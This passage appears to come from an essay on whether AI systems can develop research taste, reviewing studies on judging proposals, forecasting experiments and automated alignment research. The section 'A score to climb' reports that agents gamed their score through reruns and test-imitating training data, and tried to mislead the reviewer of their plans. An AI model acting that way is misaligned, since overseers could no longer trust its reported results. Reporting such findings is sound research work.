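Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals answering questions about AI safety. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, so the measure would not rise just because partners had persuaded each other.

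Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% among the preferences that researchers felt strongly about afterwards. Some disagreements were about which techniques would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The final test kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The team estimates that people agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

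Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 agreed more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Models may give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question.

The difference between 60% and 77% accuracy matters more when one choice follows another. Suppose a researcher compares four ideas in two pairs, then compares the two winners. The best idea has to win twice. If the judge's errors are independent, a judge who is right 60% of the time picks the best idea with probability 0.60² = 0.36, and this probability falls further with more rounds.

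| Judge is right | Best of 4 ideas wins (2 rounds) | Best of 64 ideas wins (6 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (chance) | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 77% | 59% | 21% |

Missing the best idea matters little if the winner is nearly as good. But a judge's errors may not be independent from round to round. A judge who likes fashionable topics would favour them in every round, so a longer knockout would select for fashion.

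Nobody carried out these proposals, so a model that agreed perfectly with the experts would be no better than they are and would repeat their mistakes. Experts also disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals, for example because one valued new concepts and another valued wide use. Anyone who trains a model on expert taste therefore has to choose which experts it should follow.

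### What researchers did next

Later papers record what a whole field chose to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with papers people published in those areas in 2026.

The comparison covered the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to features that papers seldom share. Even human papers overlap little by this measure. In machine learning systems, the closest other papers of 2026 covered 13.6% of a typical paper's content. The agents' proposals reached only 18% of the human level on ideas, averaged over the experiments, and 26% on the literature they cited. They matched people's problems and motivations much more often than their concrete approaches. Scores levelled off well below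 the human level even with populations of agents up to 17 times larger.

An idea that nobody else had could be brilliant, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the agents were ahead of their field, though the experts were judging expected rather than actual success.

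Later evidence can also help a model judge proposals before their outcomes are known. Fan and colleagues had a "teacher" model read what happened after a proposal, work out why a "student" model had misjudged it, and rewrite the student's scoring guide. The student then used the improved guide to judge proposals without information about what happened afterward. A supervisor does much the same when she explains to a student why a plausible project failed.

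### Experiments that someone has run

In computing, many research outcomes are easy to collect directly. The system that beat the human experts in natural language processing learned from 6,000 pairs of published ideas whose results were known. It was right 64.4% of the time on published ideas and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its examples from public leaderboards, which already list the winners.

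Such forecasts help an agent that can propose more experiments than it can run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model choose which candidate solution to run next after reading the plans, the code and the results so far. This raised an AI research agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729.

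More reasoning may not make up for missing evidence. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which of several training recipes would work best on a dataset. The models did well overall but sometimes worse than people, and giving them more time to reason helped little. Their choices also varied too little from one dataset to another, although the best recipe should depend on the dataset.

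*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) mentions that Yang and colleagues train research agents on predicted results instead of real ones. This avoids running the experiments, but an agent would learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer than these forecasts to a researcher's sense of her own project. It had six models design small experiments, forecast the results and rank the experiments before anyone ran them. Each model read a recent paper on language processing and proposed five experiments, with a threshold for success. A separate model then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, which produced 415 sets of forecasts and results.

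The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments succeed. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so what the agent had read and considered while designing the experiments made no measurable difference. This may be partly because each description had to be complete enough for a different model to carry it out.

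The rankings were less informative. An agent's favourite experiment was also the one a panel of three models valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote down first did about as well, and in 47% of cases it was the favourite. The agents tended to start with the obvious idea and then prefer it. All the quality judgments came from models, so there are no human scores to compare them with.

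Kanke's study also shows a problem with using forecasts like these as a reward. The agents set their own thresholds, and two of the models set theirs so strictly that only 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for two others. In one case, four experiments tested the same hypothesis, and the panel thought all four results supported it. Three passed a threshold of 5 points, and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. An agent rewarded for passing would learn to set low thresholds, while one rewarded only for accurate forecasts could propose experiments whose results are obvious in advance.

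A fixed problem with a score avoids this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The standard for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the taste. By this measure, the best models' taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

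If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be sixteenfold, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from about fivefold to over a hundredfold. The test covers only experiments on a problem that someone else chose, although Jaffe and Sherburn also count picking interesting problems as part of research taste.

### A score to climb

The strongest machine results so far come from replacing the slow outcome with a fast, measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as flattering users or helping with harmful requests. In each attempt, the agents trained a model for about half an hour and then saw its score on three to five tests.

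Each method's score was the geometric mean, across the tests, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a method achieves half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy test. For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a test that the agents never saw.

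The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try again after seeing a score and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

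In a comparison more relevant to research taste, the team found that agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own. Because the agents got a new score every half hour, their starting point didn't matter much, but it matters a great deal for the biologist, who gets two verdicts a year.

The agents also tried to game the score. A monitor reviewed 1,601 methods, and the team confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Keeping the best of ten such runs adds about 1.5 standard deviations by chance alone. In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer of their plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none of the final methods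 came from cheating.

This was about 2% of methods, under close supervision and on problems with good tests. The team warns that more determined agents could manipulate the evaluation, and that the results may not extend to research without a reliable score. They also note that some bad behaviour might appear only after days of work, which would slow the loop that made this approach successful.

### Two arguments about how soon

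People learn to do research without a reward for every step, and some infer that machines can too. Sutskever considers human learning proof that this is possible, and told Patel he expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Patel's remark about mentoring researchers without verifiable rewards supports the same inference. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. Their rewards would combine real-world measurements, such as exam results, costs or health, and users would adjust the combination. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

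The best reply to the human example is that people have inherited rewards, decades of experience with a body, and the accumulated results of everyone who taught them. Their success shows that a learner with all of these can do research without dense rewards. It doesn't show which of them a machine could do without, or how long the others would take to build. Sutskever himself allows that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the human example harder to copy.

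The opposite argument is that people have a reliable inner signal which machines lack, so today's methods will stall until someone supplies it. Sutskever holds this view as well, and the two are compatible. He thinks the human value function is very robust and that current models generalise far worse than people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that useful general AI was about a decade away. He complained that reinforcement learning draws too little information from a long attempt, whereas a person would review which parts had gone well. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will plateau. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects the next step to be a brain-like system in which a learned critic guides the choice of actions.

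However, machines may not need a signal as good as a person's if they can get outcomes more cheaply. Kanke collected 415 experimental results, as many as the biologist would see in five careers, for roughly $1,600 in model and computing costs before the audits. Copies of a model can share what each one learns, and Sutton thinks this would be a huge saving over people, who each have to start again. The human signal is also less reliable than the argument assumes, at least for choosing between published research ideas. The faster doubling that Jaffe and Sherburn measured began in December 2025, shortly after Sutskever and Karpathy gave their interviews.

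Even in AI, not every idea can be tested quickly with little computing. Patel asked Sutskever how Sutskever's company would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer, the design behind today's language models, and which would fail at scale. The transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing. Sutskever answered that the original transformer experiments used at most 64 chips, and that his company has enough computing to convince itself and others. If he is right, a small test is a good guide to a large one, and AI researchers can calibrate their judgment quickly. Otherwise, some of the field's most important outcomes also come slowly and take a lot of computing.

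In the biologist's field, running more copies of a model doesn't make a gap in a layer of cells close any faster. Machines could run many dishes at once, and simulations might eventually replace some of the dishes, but someone would still have to show that the simulations predict what real cells do. Machines may advance soonest where a result takes half an hour and latest where it takes two years, so both arguments about timing could be right for different kinds of research.
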